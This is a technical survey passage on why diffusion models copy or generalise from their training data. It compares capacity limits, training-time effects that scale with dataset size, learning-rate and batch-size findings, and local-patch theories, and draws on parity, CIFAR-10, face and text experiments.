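Parity shows how much cheaper a rule can be than a list. The exact fit to 4,096 strings of 36 bits is a weighted average of those strings, so a network that computes it has to hold all of them, and twice as many strings take twice the room. The population denoiser for parity in groups of three averages over 16.8 million strings, which looks much worse, but the average simplifies. The groups are independent, so a denoiser can treat each one separately. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the noisy coordinates of one group, and let tⱼ = tanh(xⱼ/σ²), which is the best estimate of bit j from its own coordinate alone. The best estimate of the first bit is then

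D₁ = (t₁ + t₂t₃) / (1 + t₁t₂t₃).

The product t₂t₃ appears because an even number of minus signs makes the first bit equal to the product of the other two. For the string (+,−,−) at σ = 2, each t has magnitude 0.245 and the formula gives 0.30, the same value as the average over all four valid strings. The formula applies to every bit of every group and doesn't contain N. In larger groups the product includes all the other bits, so the formula grows with G, not with the number of valid strings.

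A small network could still store part of the list and do badly on the rest. But storing a string lowers the loss only on that string, whereas learning the rule lowers it on every string and takes a number of parameters that doesn't grow with N. When the data follow a rule and N is large enough, a shortage of parameters should therefore favour learning the rule, provided that training can find it.

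*Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) makes a similar comparison for continuous data with a smooth density. It constructs one network that approximates the score of the exact fit and another that approximates the population score. Up to logarithmic factors, the first network's parameter count is proportional to N. The second has about ε^(−d/2β) parameters regardless of N, where ε is the permitted error, d is the dimension and β measures the smoothness of the density.

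The theorem shows that networks of these two sizes are large enough, but it doesn't rule out a smaller network for the exact fit, even though the abstract presents growth with N as a requirement. The second figure can be enormous. With d = 3,072 (the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image), β = 10 and ε = 0.01, it is about 10³⁰⁷. So for photographs, the theorem gives a smaller size for the population score than for the exact fit only if the density is extremely smooth.

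The exact fit is also steep. As a noisy point crosses the midpoint between two training samples a distance Δ apart, the output switches from one to the other, with a slope of Δ²/4σ². For two of the three-bit training strings Δ² is 8, so at σ = 0.1 the output moves 200 times as fast as the input. A network with small weights can't easily change its output that fast, so weight decay, which penalises large weights, should reduce copying. Gu, Du and colleagues observed this in *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, where the memorisation ratio on 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images fell from 92% without weight decay to 1% at the strongest setting. Both models had the same number of parameters, so parameter count is at best a rough guide to capacity. On bit strings, penalising steepness doesn't favour the rule, because the population denoiser has to switch just as sharply between neighbouring valid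 strings.

### Early experiments on images

Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2023) argued in *Diffusion Probabilistic Models Generalize when They Fail to Memorize* that memorisation and generalisation are mutually exclusive in diffusion models. According to Gu and colleagues, they hypothesised that these models fail to memorise when the dataset is large and the network comparatively narrow.

To measure the threshold, Gu and colleagues define *effective model memorisation* as the largest training set size N at which at least 90% of the outputs are copies by the one-third test. They trained a standard network on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and found no copies among 10,000 outputs at any point in training. With 20,000 or 10,000 images, the share of copies stayed close to zero, and with 5,000 or 2,000 images, copies appeared. When they trained for ten times the usual number of epochs (passes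 through the training set), the share exceeded 90% at N = 1,000.

They then varied the network, a U-Net, a common architecture for images. Widening it from 128 to 320 channels, which brought it to 219 million parameters, raised the threshold from about 1,000 images to about 5,000. Adding layers raised the threshold only up to a point, after which it fell again. The deepest network had 138 million parameters, 63% as many as the widest, but its threshold was between 1,000 and 2,000 images, at most 40% as high. This is likely because very deep versions are hard to train (even deeper ones sometimes failed altogether). The threshold therefore depends on how much the network stores during training, and not only on how much its parameters could hold.

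The size of each image matters too. If storage were the only limit, halving the height and width of every image should let the network hold four times as many. Gu and colleagues found thresholds of about 1,000 images at 32 × 32 pixels, slightly over 4,000 at 16 × 16 and about 8,000 at 8 × 8. The first halving raised the threshold about fourfold, as expected, but the second only about doubled it.

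Counting bits also helps explain a comparison they draw with classifiers. An image classifier with under 25 million parameters can memorise the labels of nearly all of ImageNet's 1.28 million images, while their diffusion network, with 56 million, could not memorise 50,000 small CIFAR-10 images. A label chosen from 1,000 carries about 10 bits, and an uncompressed CIFAR-10 image takes 24,576, so the labels total about 13 million bits and the images about 1.2 billion. The figure for the images is an upper limit, since images can be compressed and a copy need not match every pixel, but even after a good deal of compression they would take more bits than the labels.

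In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Guth and colleagues trained two networks on separate sets of N faces, varying N from 1 to 100,000 while keeping the architecture fixed. Up to N = 100, each network generated near copies of its own training images. At 1,000, the outputs still resembled a training image but were distorted in places. At 100,000, the two networks generated almost identical faces, which resembled nothing in either training set. The error on training images also matched the error on test images at every noise level.

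This experiment kept the network's size fixed, so it can't show that size set the threshold. Limited capacity might explain why a network doesn't copy 100,000 faces, but not why two networks trained on different faces would converge on the same solution. Kadkhodaie and colleagues attribute that to the networks' inductive bias, which they argue suits photographs.

### Associative memory and the samples in between

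Pham, Raya and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization to Generalization*, examined what a diffusion model generates when its training set just exceeds what it can memorise. They borrowed a theory from *associative memories*, networks that physicists and neuroscientists have studied since the 1980s as models of recall. The best known is the Hopfield network, which stores patterns of bits. It assigns an energy to every possible state and flips bits only when this doesn't raise the energy, until the state reaches an energy minimum. Storing a pattern means creating a minimum at that pattern, so that a corrupted version returns to the original.

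With the classical storage method, a Hopfield network of n units can hold about 0.14n random patterns. Beyond that, the patterns interfere and the network can no longer recall any of them. Interference also creates *spurious states*, which are energy minima that match no stored pattern. For decades researchers treated these as defects.

The exact fit of a diffusion model has an energy of almost the same form as a modern associative memory:

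E(x) = −2σ² log Σᵢ exp(−‖x − yᵢ‖²/2σ²).

The training samples yᵢ take the place of the stored patterns, and the noise level σ acts like a temperature. At low noise, every training sample has its own minimum. At higher noise, neighbouring minima merge into one that lies between them. With only two training samples, (+,+,+) and (−,−,+), the minima would merge once σ exceeded √2, and the single minimum would be at (0, 0, +), which is neither training sample.

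That calculation applies to the exact fit, whose sampler still ends at the training samples when the noise reaches zero. Experiments are needed to determine whether a trained network has lasting spurious states. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (Pham, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes the earlier study, gives the fullest account. For each of four image collections, Pham and collaborators trained diffusion models on 38 training sets, ranging from two images to the whole collection. From each model they generated four times as many images as it had trained on. They classified an output as memorised if it was very close to a training image, as spurious if it was very close to another output but not to any training image, and as generalised if it was close to neither. They reasoned that a sampler that falls into a distinct minimum will end up there repeatedly, whereas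 one in a flat region will hardly ever stop at the same place twice.

As N grew, memorised images gave way to generalised ones, and the share of spurious images peaked at the boundary between the two, at about 4% on CIFAR-10. The height of the peak is not very meaningful, since it rose to about 6% when twice as many images were generated, and the distance cut-offs were set partly by eye for each N. But these changes happened in the same order in all four collections.

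One spurious image, which the model generated repeatedly, was a shirt with a single sleeve. The training set contained shirts with two sleeves and shirts with none. The theory predicts such images when a memory is overloaded, but a one-sleeved shirt is a mistake, so a model that runs out of capacity can generate novel samples that are invalid.

Pham also used a small dataset with a known rule, points on a circle of radius 1. With two training points, the model returned those two. With about nine, it began to form new minima away from the training points, but that alone doesn't show that it had learned the circle. With 1,000, its samples lay close to the entire circle.

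### How far the threshold moves with size

If capacity sets the threshold, a larger network should need more data before it stops copying. Two of these studies varied the width of a U-Net enough to test this.

| Images and study | What marks the threshold | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Gu and colleagues | Largest N with 90% copies | 128 channels: about 1,000 | 320 channels: about 5,000 |
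| CIFAR-10, Pham | N with most spurious images | 8.9 million parameters: 2,568 | 35.7 million: 5,862 |
| Churches, Pham | N with most spurious images | 27.4 million parameters: 4,862 | 109.7 million: 6,086 |

The threshold moved in the predicted direction every time. But if each image took up a fixed number of parameters, quadrupling the parameters should quadruple the threshold. In Pham's experiments, it multiplied the threshold by 2.3 for CIFAR-10 and by only 1.25 for churches. Gu and colleagues found a more nearly proportional increase, with about six times the parameters giving roughly five times the threshold.

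The training budgets may explain part of the difference. Gu and colleagues trained for the same number of epochs on every training set, so each image got the same number of passes whatever N was. Pham trained for a fixed number of steps, so each image got fewer passes as N grew. With a fixed number of steps, a large network might stop copying at some N because it made too few passes over each image, even though it had the capacity to memorise them.

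The same problem affects *Probing Cosmology with Diffusion Models* (Pan and Kern, October 2026), which trained U-Nets on maps of hydrogen gas in simulated universes. It counted an output as a copy if it was closer to some training map than 95% of the training maps are to each other. When N doubled from 512 to 1,024, the share of outputs that were not copies rose from 34% to 100% for a medium-sized network and from 17% to 84% for a larger one. The transition was sharp and came at a larger N for the larger network, as the capacity view predicts. But every network trained for 200,000 steps of 32 maps, which is 12,500 passes through the smaller set and 6,250 through the larger. Pan and Kern point out that the location of the transition partly reflects this choice.

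Their data are also useful because part of the rule is known from physics. They trained a second group of models to generate maps for a requested density of matter, and used a separate network to estimate the density from each map. For each of 32 universes kept out of training, they generated 64 maps and checked whether the requested density fell within the middle 68% of the estimates. With maps taken from the simulations instead, it did for 27 of the 32. A model trained on 64 maps produced copies, and because its outputs hardly varied, the requested density fell within the range for only 9.

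At N = 1,024 the outputs were no longer copies, but they lacked about a third of the variation at large scales, and the count was only 15. It reached 25 at N = 4,096. Somewhere between these two sizes, models no longer memorised but had not yet learned the physics. A strict reading of the capacity view does not easily explain this gap, because the model could already no longer copy at N = 1,024 and this did not make it more accurate, whereas more data did.

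### Capacity of language models in bits

Text allows a more direct measurement, because a language model's loss is already an amount of information. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, trained transformers on random strings of tokens, which have no rule to learn. Recording such a string takes a known number of bits, and a trained model reduces that number to its loss on the string, measured in bits. The difference must be information that the model has stored. As they added more strings, the total stored grew and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models.

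Real text has structure, so a model can also save bits by learning the language. To separate this from memorisation, Morris and colleagues compare the model with a reference model that stands in for general knowledge of language. They count only the information the model stores about its particular training texts beyond that general knowledge as *unintended memorisation*. Models memorised until they reached capacity. When the data exceeded that capacity, memorisation of individual texts declined and the models began to generalise, which is close to what would be expected on the capacity view.

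The estimate also shows when limited capacity can't explain generalisation. Under parity in groups of three, memorising 4,096 training strings saves 12 bits per string compared with knowing only the rule, or about 49,000 bits in all. At 3.6 bits per parameter, this takes about 14,000 parameters. A network with millions of parameters has far more capacity than this, so if it generates new valid strings, something other than limited capacity must be keeping it from copying.

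Pham found a similar effect of size in language models that start from random words and repeatedly correct them, instead of writing from left to right. Pham trained three models, with about 24, 135 and 384 million parameters, then replaced some of the words in a sentence at random and checked how many the model restored. After training on little text, the models restored training sentences perfectly and failed on unseen ones. With more text, the restoration rates for training and unseen sentences converged, but the largest model needed a much larger share of the dataset to reach that point.

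### Networks with room to spare

The main difficulty for the capacity view is that networks large enough to memorise their training samples still generate new ones for much of their training. Gu and colleagues saw the memorisation ratio rise as training went on, with the same network and the same images. The network's size can't have kept it from copying early in training, since it copied later at the same size.

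Their largest threshold also looks small next to what the parameters might store. If the estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter applied to image models, the network with 219 million parameters could store about 32,000 uncompressed CIFAR-10 images, yet it reached 90% copies only when trained on about 5,000 or fewer. The estimate comes from a different kind of model and data, so this comparison is only suggestive. Gu and colleagues also gave each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images its own arbitrary label and trained the network to generate an image from a label. The share of copies rose from zero to over 65%. The labels add some parameters, so the two networks aren't exactly comparable, but a hard limit on storage now seems a less likely reason for the original network's failure to copy a single image.

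*Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* tries to reduce memorisation by removing capacity from a transformer trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Initially, 74% of the transformer's samples were copies. Removing the least important fifth of its attention heads and training it a little further reduced this to 69%, and removing a random fifth reduced it to 67%. Copying fell, as the view predicts, but it should probably have fallen further if the network was at the limit of its capacity.

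Marion and Wu tested the effect of model size more systematically on CIFAR-10, training U-Nets with 3, 8, 26, 93 and 201 million parameters on sets of 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 images. They took memorisation to begin when the training loss separated from the test loss. They measured quality by the smallest distance between generated and real images that each model reached before that point.

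If only the ratio of capacity to data mattered, enlarging the network should have the same effects as shrinking the dataset. Both made memorisation start earlier, but shrinking the dataset made the images worse, while enlarging the network made them better, even though larger networks had less time to train before copying began. Marion and Wu conclude that no simple capacity argument can explain this, and that the path the network takes during training must matter. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models generalise *because* they are small, since the smaller networks in this range copied later but also produced worse images.

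More capacity doesn't always help, though. *Provable Separations* also reports experiments on a mixture of eight Gaussians in 32 dimensions, where the population distribution is known exactly. With 10,000 training points, wider networks fitted the population better. With 3,200, wide networks copied their training points and fitted the population badly. In a two-dimensional version, the smallest network copied nothing but failed to capture the distribution at all. The capacity view therefore requires a network that is large enough to learn the rule but too small to memorise the training points.

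Defenders of the view can reply that all these networks stopped training at some point. Bonnaire and colleagues find that the training time before memorisation starts grows in proportion to N, so even a very large network can train for a long time without copying. If training never stops, the outcome depends on whether the network can eventually reach the exact fit. They find that overfitting disappears at infinite training time only when N exceeds a threshold that depends on the model, so below that threshold a network that keeps training will eventually copy.

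Both sides could then be right about different situations. Capacity determines what a network would end up learning if training went on forever, and it may be enough on its own to prevent copying when the network is too small to store its training set. It is hard to tell from a finite run whether a network is that small. When Gu and colleagues found no copies at N = 50,000, even after 12,000 epochs, the network might have been too small to memorise the data, or it might have needed another 100,000 epochs. If a network could memorise its data but hasn't done so yet, capacity doesn't explain what it has learned so far.

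## The view that models learn the distribution first and memorise later

A network that could store its training set may not have done so because storing it takes a long time. Two groups proposed this independently in May 2025. They found that a diffusion model first learns what its training samples share with the rest of the population, and begins to reproduce individual samples only after a time that grows in proportion to the training set size N. If training stops between these two points, the model generates new samples, even if the same network would have copied its training set later.

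### Faces with training sets of different sizes

Bonnaire and colleagues trained U-Nets on between 128 and 32,768 photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrities' faces. They converted the photographs to greyscale and shrank them to 32 × 32 pixels. Their main network had 4 million parameters. At 40 points in each run, they generated 10,000 images, compared them with unseen faces using FID, and counted copies with the one-third test.

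No program can check whether a face is valid, so the paper used FID to judge when the model had learned to generate good faces. FID stopped improving after about 100,000 steps (τ_gen), whatever the number of training images, N. Copies of training images appeared after τ_mem ≈ 300N steps.

With N = 1,024, copying should therefore begin at about 307,000 steps, which leaves a window of about 200,000 steps in which the faces are both good and new. None of the generated images was a copy at 190,000 steps, but 47% were at 1.62 million. With N = 32,768, copying should begin at 9.8 million steps, which makes the window nearly 50 times as long. With fewer than about 300 faces there is no window, because the network starts to copy before its faces are good. For data with a known rule, Wang and colleagues call the corresponding period between τ_rule and τ_mem the *innovation window*.

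Bonnaire and colleagues also varied the width of the network and found that both times shrink in proportion to it. Their fitted relations give roughly these values:

| Width | Parameters | Good faces by | Copies from, if N = 1,024 | Smallest N with a window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 million | 190,000 steps | 610,000 steps | 300 |
| 32 | 4 million | 94,000 steps | 310,000 steps | 300 |
| 64 | 16 million | 47,000 steps | 150,000 steps | 300 |

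A wider network starts copying its training images sooner, but it also generates good faces sooner, so the smallest training set size N that leaves a window between the two hardly changes. If capacity set this minimum, sixteen times as many parameters should have raised it considerably. However, Bonnaire and colleagues tested only three widths and leave the full dependence on network size to later work.

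These relations may also explain some of the thresholds that looked like evidence for the capacity view. Suppose every network trains for a million steps. The network of width 32 then copies only if N is below about 3,300, and doubling the width doubles this threshold because the wider network memorises twice as fast. Doubling the width also roughly quadruples the number of parameters, so the threshold would appear to depend on parameter count even if no network had reached its capacity. Pham trained for a fixed number of steps and found a similar increase for CIFAR-10 but a much smaller one for churches.

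A low FID doesn't establish that a model has learned the population distribution. Bonnaire and colleagues provide a check using a mixture of two Gaussians in eight dimensions, where the population is known exactly. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the generated and true distributions fell to nearly zero in a time that didn't depend on N, then began to rise at a time proportional to N, when the model started to copy its training samples. The model therefore learned the distribution before it memorised, although two Gaussians are much easier to learn than faces.

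### Larger networks and text

The run with 32,768 faces lasted 11 million steps, and its training and test losses were still close at the end. This doesn't distinguish the two views, because the run ended only a little after copying was predicted to start, and the network may have been too small to memorise that many images. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured in language models, 4 million parameters could store fewer than 2,000 such images uncompressed.

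Favero and colleagues trained a much larger network, with about 500 million parameters, on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. By the same rough estimate, it could store the largest of these training sets four times over. The training and validation losses still fell together at first and separated at a time nearly proportional to N. After 262,144 steps, the share of generated images that were copies ranged from 1% for the largest training set to 100% for the smaller ones. When they stopped training on the largest set at about τ_mem, the network generated no copies and had an FID of 5.4, which is a good score. Lack of capacity can't easily explain the absence of copies, because the same network copied some of the training images when trained for longer.

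They also trained two networks on separate sets of 2,048 CelebA faces and compared their outputs from the same starting noise throughout training. The outputs were nearly identical until τ_mem. After that, they grew less alike, and each network's images moved closer to its own training set. Kadkhodaie and colleagues had made this comparison only at the end of training, and found that the outputs matched when the training sets were large but not when they were small. Here both outcomes occurred in the same pair of networks at different times.

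For text, Favero and colleagues used a masked diffusion model, which hides characters at random instead of adding Gaussian noise and learns to predict them from those still visible. To generate text, it starts with every character hidden and fills them in over many steps. They trained a 165-million-parameter model on 64 to 1,024 passages from Wikipedia, each 256 characters long. Its predictions on unseen text improved until a time proportional to N and then suddenly got worse, as it began to reproduce training passages with a few wrong letters. The linear relation also held when they took Stable Diffusion, a large image generator already trained on a vast collection, and fine-tuned it on up to 8,192 captioned pictures.

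The linear relation was much more consistent across set-ups than the number of steps per sample. The CIFAR-10 network was already copying some images from its largest training set after 16 steps per image, compared with about 300 in the face experiments. It was far larger, and it used Adam, an optimiser that often needs fewer steps than the stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum used for the faces. The 300N figure is therefore specific to the face set-up.

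### Why individual samples take longer to fit

Favero and colleagues explain the delay by splitting the score of the exact fit into the population score, which is the same for every training set, and a remainder that depends on the samples in the set.

At low noise and close to a training sample yᵢ, the exact fit outputs yᵢ for every noisy point x. Its score there is (yᵢ − x)/σ², which points towards yᵢ. If the population is spread smoothly over the images near yᵢ, the population score is much weaker. The remainder then points inwards around each training sample, in a region about as wide as the noise level σ.

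The training loss is an average over N samples, so each sample has a weight of 1/N. A change to the network that helps with all the samples receives N contributions of size 1/N, so its gradient doesn't depend on N. Fitting the pattern around a single sample yᵢ helps only with noisy versions of yᵢ, so the gradient is N times smaller and gradient descent needs about N times as many steps. Fitting one pattern doesn't help with the next, because each points towards a different sample.

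Suppose, for illustration, that the error in the shared part shrinks as e^(−t) and the error in each local pattern as e^(−t/N), where t is training time. With N = 1,000, the shared error has almost vanished by t = 10, when the network has fitted only 1% of each local pattern. It reaches 95% at t = 3,000.

To calculate the time, Favero and colleagues replace the network with kernel regression, which behaves like a very wide network whose weights barely change during training. The kernel K(x, x′) determines how much a correction at x′ changes the output at x. They assume the kernel depends only on the distance r between the two points and is approximately κ₀ − Cr^ν at short distances, where κ₀, C and ν are constants.

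The constant κ₀ changes the output by the same amount on every side of yᵢ, so it can't produce arrows that point inwards from opposite sides. Only the second term can, and across a region of width σ it has a size of about σ^ν. Together with the weight of 1/N, this gives a learning rate for the local pattern proportional to σ^ν/N, and therefore

τ_mem ≳ N/σ^ν.

For a wide network of ReLU units, the most common kind of artificial neuron, ν is 1, so halving the noise level doubles the time. In a simulation with a one-hidden-layer network, the time did grow in proportion to N and to 1/σ, and it still did when the initial weights let the network move away from kernel behaviour.

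The bound covers one noise level at a time and assumes that σ is much smaller than the distance between training samples. Because it comes from an average over the components of each local pattern, it limits how soon the slowest component can be learned, but others could be learned earlier. It also requires the population score to be smooth over distances of about σ, which is plausible for photographs but not for bit strings. For parity, the population denoiser also outputs the training string when given a low-noise version of it, so there is no local pattern to add. The population and empirical denoisers differ mainly at higher noise, where a noisy training string could also have come from a valid string outside the training set. The model can learn to give that training string more weight than its unseen neighbours only from noisy versions of it, so the weight of 1/N should still matter,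 but the dependence on σ may differ.

Bonnaire and colleagues derive the same dependence on N from a different simplified model, a two-layer network whose first layer stays at its random initial values. They can solve the equations for training the second layer exactly for high-dimensional Gaussian data, because the equations are linear. When the hidden units far outnumber the samples, the network learns along two separate groups of directions. It learns the population score along the fast directions, at a speed that doesn't depend on N, and fits individual samples along the slow ones, over a time proportional to N. Once N exceeds the number of hidden units, the network can't memorise its samples, however long it trains.

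Both calculations show that the time needed to learn the shared part doesn't grow with N, but not that this time is short. It also depends on the data and the network, and for a difficult rule it could be longer than N/σ^ν. The network would then start fitting individual samples before it had learned the rule.

### Does repetition cause memorisation?

A larger training set also means that the network sees each sample less often. With N training samples and a fixed batch of B samples per step, it has seen each one about τB/N times after τ steps. In the face experiments, where B was 512 for the larger training sets, the network had seen each face about 150,000 times when copying began, regardless of N. A network might therefore memorise a sample once it has seen it often enough.

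Wang and colleagues plot memorisation curves for different training set sizes N against τB/N, where τ is the number of training steps and B is the batch size. The curves nearly coincide, and they suggest that the number of gradient updates per example governs memorisation. But they used a batch size of 256 throughout. With B fixed, τB/N is proportional to τ/N, so the curves would coincide whether memorisation depended on views per sample or on steps divided by N.

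Bonnaire and colleagues tested whether a model starts copying its training images after a fixed number of views of each one. They trained on 128 to 512 faces with the whole training set in every batch, so the network saw every face once per step. The step at which copying began, τ_mem, still grew in proportion to the number of faces, N. The network needed about four times as many views of each face to start copying from a set of 512 as from a set of 128.

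Favero and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on 128 samples and varied the batch size from 8 to the full 128. Memorisation began after the same number of steps, even though the largest batch had shown the network each sample 16 times as often as the smallest. Both groups conclude that repeated exposure is not the cause of memorisation.

This can happen because a sample's average weight in the loss doesn't depend on the batch size B. Each sample appears in a fraction B/N of the steps and has a weight of 1/B in the batch average when it appears, so its average weight per step is 1/N.

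However, Marion and Wu found the opposite when they varied the batch size for U-Nets trained on CIFAR-10. Increasing it from 16 to 128 images made memorisation begin after about an eighth as many steps, as expected if memorisation begins after a fixed number of image views.

| Data and network | What varied | Steps before memorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, U-Net | N from 128 to 512, whole set in each batch | Proportional to N |
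| Two Gaussians, small residual network | N from 256 to 4,096, whole set in each batch | Proportional to N |
| Gaussian points, one hidden layer | Batch from 8 to 128, N = 128 | No change |
| CIFAR-10, U-Net | Batch from 16 to 128 | Proportional to 1/B |
| 36-bit strings, transformer | N, with batches of 256 | Nearly proportional to N |

A fixed number of views can't explain the first two rows, and the fourth row rules out the third as a general law. The optimiser may account for part of the disagreement. Marion and Wu used Adam, which divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's typical size. In small batches, random variation inflates this estimate, so each step makes less progress in any consistent direction. Larger batches reduce the variation and should make memorisation happen earlier. But this effect would make memorisation at most √8, or about 2.8, times faster with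 a batch eight times as large, and they observed a factor of eight. Adam also doesn't always make the number of views decisive, because Bonnaire and colleagues used it for some of their runs on the two Gaussians and τ_mem still grew with N. The obvious next test is to vary the optimiser and the batch size together on one network, which none of these studies did.

The disagreement matters less for the main claim, because in all of these experiments more data postpones memorisation roughly in proportion to N when the batch size is fixed, as it usually is in practice.

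### Large learning rates

Training may also fail to settle at the exact fit because its steps are too large. Consider a single parameter w with loss λw²/2, where λ is the curvature. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηλ. If ηλ is 2.5, each step multiplies w by −1.5, so w moves further from the minimum at w = 0. Gradient descent can settle only in a minimum whose curvature is at most 2/η.

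Wu, Marion and colleagues (2025) apply this condition to denoising in *Taking a Big Step*. The exact fit is steep at low noise, so a network that represents it sits in a sharply curved part of the loss. They prove that if the learning rate exceeds a certain multiple of σ², and σ is small enough, SGD can't settle stably at a minimum arbitrarily close to the exact fit. The proof covers one-dimensional data, a single noise level and networks with one hidden layer.

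The theorem guarantees that the network differs from the exact fit, but the minimum gap is very small. This minimum, measured in loss, depends on the largest weights the network may use, and with the limit Wu and colleagues suggest, it shrinks as σ²⁰. A network could therefore satisfy the theorem and still produce near copies of its training samples.

Their experiments show a larger effect. They trained a network on ten points from a two-dimensional Gaussian, making more passes through the data at lower learning rates so that the runs would converge to a similar degree. At a learning rate of 0.05, the generated points lay close to the training points, but at a rate of 2 they were spread out much like the population. The same shift occurred when the learning rate was fixed and the number of dimensions increased.

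As the learning rate rose, the model moved towards a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the training points. That is a good result when the population is Gaussian, but it wouldn't be for parity. Means and covariances don't capture parity in groups of three, so rounding the Gaussian's samples to bits would give nearly random strings, which are new but mostly invalid. Wu and colleagues note that their results don't guarantee better samples at higher learning rates.

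On CIFAR-10, Marion and Wu tested learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.0004, with the highest close to the limit at which training still worked. They measured progress by the number of steps times the learning rate, and on that scale higher rates delayed memorisation. Higher rates also gave better images before memorisation began. But the networks still memorised, and the improvement came during training, whereas the theorem concerns only where training can settle. A high learning rate may well reduce memorisation, but Bonnaire and colleagues used the same rate for every training set, so the rate can't explain why τ_mem grew with N.

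### Early stopping and its limits

This view implies that practitioners should stop training before τ_mem. The gap between training and validation loss can serve as a warning, since it usually opens before copies appear. Favero and colleagues also show that one can estimate the stopping time in advance. They measured τ_mem on at most 2,048 CIFAR-10 images, extrapolated to 16,384, and came within 12% of the measured value. The estimate has to come from runs with the same network and optimiser, because the number of steps per sample differs so much between set-ups.

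Choosing the stopping time by image quality is less reliable. Marion and Wu expected FID to improve until memorisation and then get worse. In their CIFAR-10 runs it improved, got worse and improved again, whether they measured it against training or test images. They found no explanation for this and didn't see it in similar experiments on ImageNet. Stopping when FID first gets worse might therefore be too soon, but waiting for the best score might produce copies of training images.

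The average time also hides differences between samples. If an image occurs 100 times in the training set, its total weight is 100/N, and by the argument from weights a network should fit it about 100 times sooner than an image that occurs once. A stopping time that suits the rest of the data could then be too late to prevent the network from memorising that image. Unlike early stopping, removing duplicates before training addresses this problem directly.

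Most importantly, early stopping works only if the model learns the rule before it starts memorising samples. Wang and colleagues found that, with too few training strings, harder versions of parity take longer to learn than the strings take to memorise. Stopping before τ_mem then gives novel samples that are mostly invalid. A model may also have learned only part of the rule when it starts copying, as Favero and colleagues observed with an artificial grammar. They see the same problem in the two networks trained on 2,048 faces each. Before τ_mem, the two networks generated nearly the same pictures, so neither was copying, but the pictures had plausible details that didn't always fit together into a face.

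## The view that novelty comes from seeing only part of each sample

A network that works on each part of an image separately would be expected to produce faces whose details look plausible but don't fit together. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) propose that working this way also explains why the images are new. If the denoiser computes each pixel from a small patch around it, one pixel can draw on one training image and a distant pixel on another, and the result is a mosaic that matches no training image as a whole. Hunt and colleagues extended the idea and worked out how large the patches can be before the mosaic becomes a copy. On this view, even a large network can avoid copying if each part of its output depends on a small enough part of the input.

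### A guessing game for each pixel

The exact fit uses the same weights wᵢ on the training images for every pixel, so as the noise falls, all the pixels converge to those of the same training image.

Kamb and Ganguli ask what the best denoiser would be if its output at pixel p could depend only on a patch Ω around p. The squared error is a sum over pixels, so one can solve for each pixel separately. The solution has the same form as before, but the weights now differ from pixel to pixel:

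D(x; σ) at p = Σᵢ wᵢ(p) yᵢ(p), where wᵢ(p) is proportional to exp(−‖x_Ω − yᵢ,Ω‖²/2σ²).

Here yᵢ(p) is the value of training image i at p, and the distance covers only the pixels inside the patch. Both papers describe this as a guessing game in which each pixel guesses, from its own noisy patch, which training image the patch came from. The guesses for two pixels whose patches don't overlap are independent at each step, so they can converge to different images.

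Kamb and Ganguli also prove that, if the sampling process converges, each pixel in the finished image takes the value at the centre of whichever training patch is closest to its own surroundings. Their simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. The exact fit generates only those two. With 3 × 3 patches, the local model can generate any black-and-white pattern in which every pixel has the majority colour of the 3 × 3 square around it, such as stripes two pixels wide. The number of these patterns grows exponentially with the size of the image.

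In this version, the model can generate a pixel in the top left corner only from the top left corners of training images. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters everywhere, are also *equivariant*, meaning that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. Equivariance alone would produce only shifted copies of training images. Combined with small patches, it lets the model generate each pixel from any part of any training image, except near the border, where the zeros surrounding the image usually reveal the pixel's position.

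### How much a patch can reveal

Hunt and colleagues consider any restriction on what each pixel's denoiser receives, not just square patches, and ask when the resulting model memorises. Their answer uses *mutual information*, which for two random quantities A and B is

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))],

summed over all pairs of values. It equals the uncertainty about A minus the average uncertainty that remains once B is known, so it is zero when the two are independent. Here A is a clean image from the population and B is a noisy patch of it. Hunt and colleagues prove that, when the training set and the patch are both large, the model memorises if I exceeds ln N and generalises if I is below ln N.

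Roughly, a patch carrying information I is compatible with a fraction e^(−I) of the population, so about N·e^(−I) of the N training images remain plausible sources. If that number is large, the denoiser averages over many images, and the average hardly depends on which ones are in the training set. If it is below 1, a single training image gets nearly all the weight.

For example, suppose that images consist of independent fair bits, that there is almost no noise, and that N = 4,096 = 2¹². Measured in bits, the threshold is log₂ N = 12. A 3 × 3 patch carries 9 bits, because it has 512 equally likely patterns, and about eight training images share each pattern. A 4 × 4 patch carries 16 bits and has 65,536 patterns, so it almost always identifies a single training image. The boundary is at 12 pixels. Noise reduces what each pixel reveals, so the boundary moves outwards:

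| Noise level σ | Information per pixel | Pixels at the boundary, N = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.16 bits | 75 |
| 1 | 0.49 bits | 25 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 bits | 13 |
| Near 0 | 1 bit | 12 |

At σ = 2, even a whole image of 36 bits carries less than 6 bits of information, so no patch is large enough to cause memorisation. By σ = 0.5, a 4 × 4 patch is large enough to cause it. To keep generalising, a model therefore has to use smaller patches as the sampler removes noise.

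Photographs follow a similar pattern. At high noise, each pixel carries information proportional to 1/σ², so a patch of width L carries an amount proportional to L²/σ². Setting this equal to ln N gives a critical width proportional to σ√(ln N). The critical width therefore grows slowly with more data. Going from 10,000 images to 100 million doubles ln N but increases the width by only 41%.

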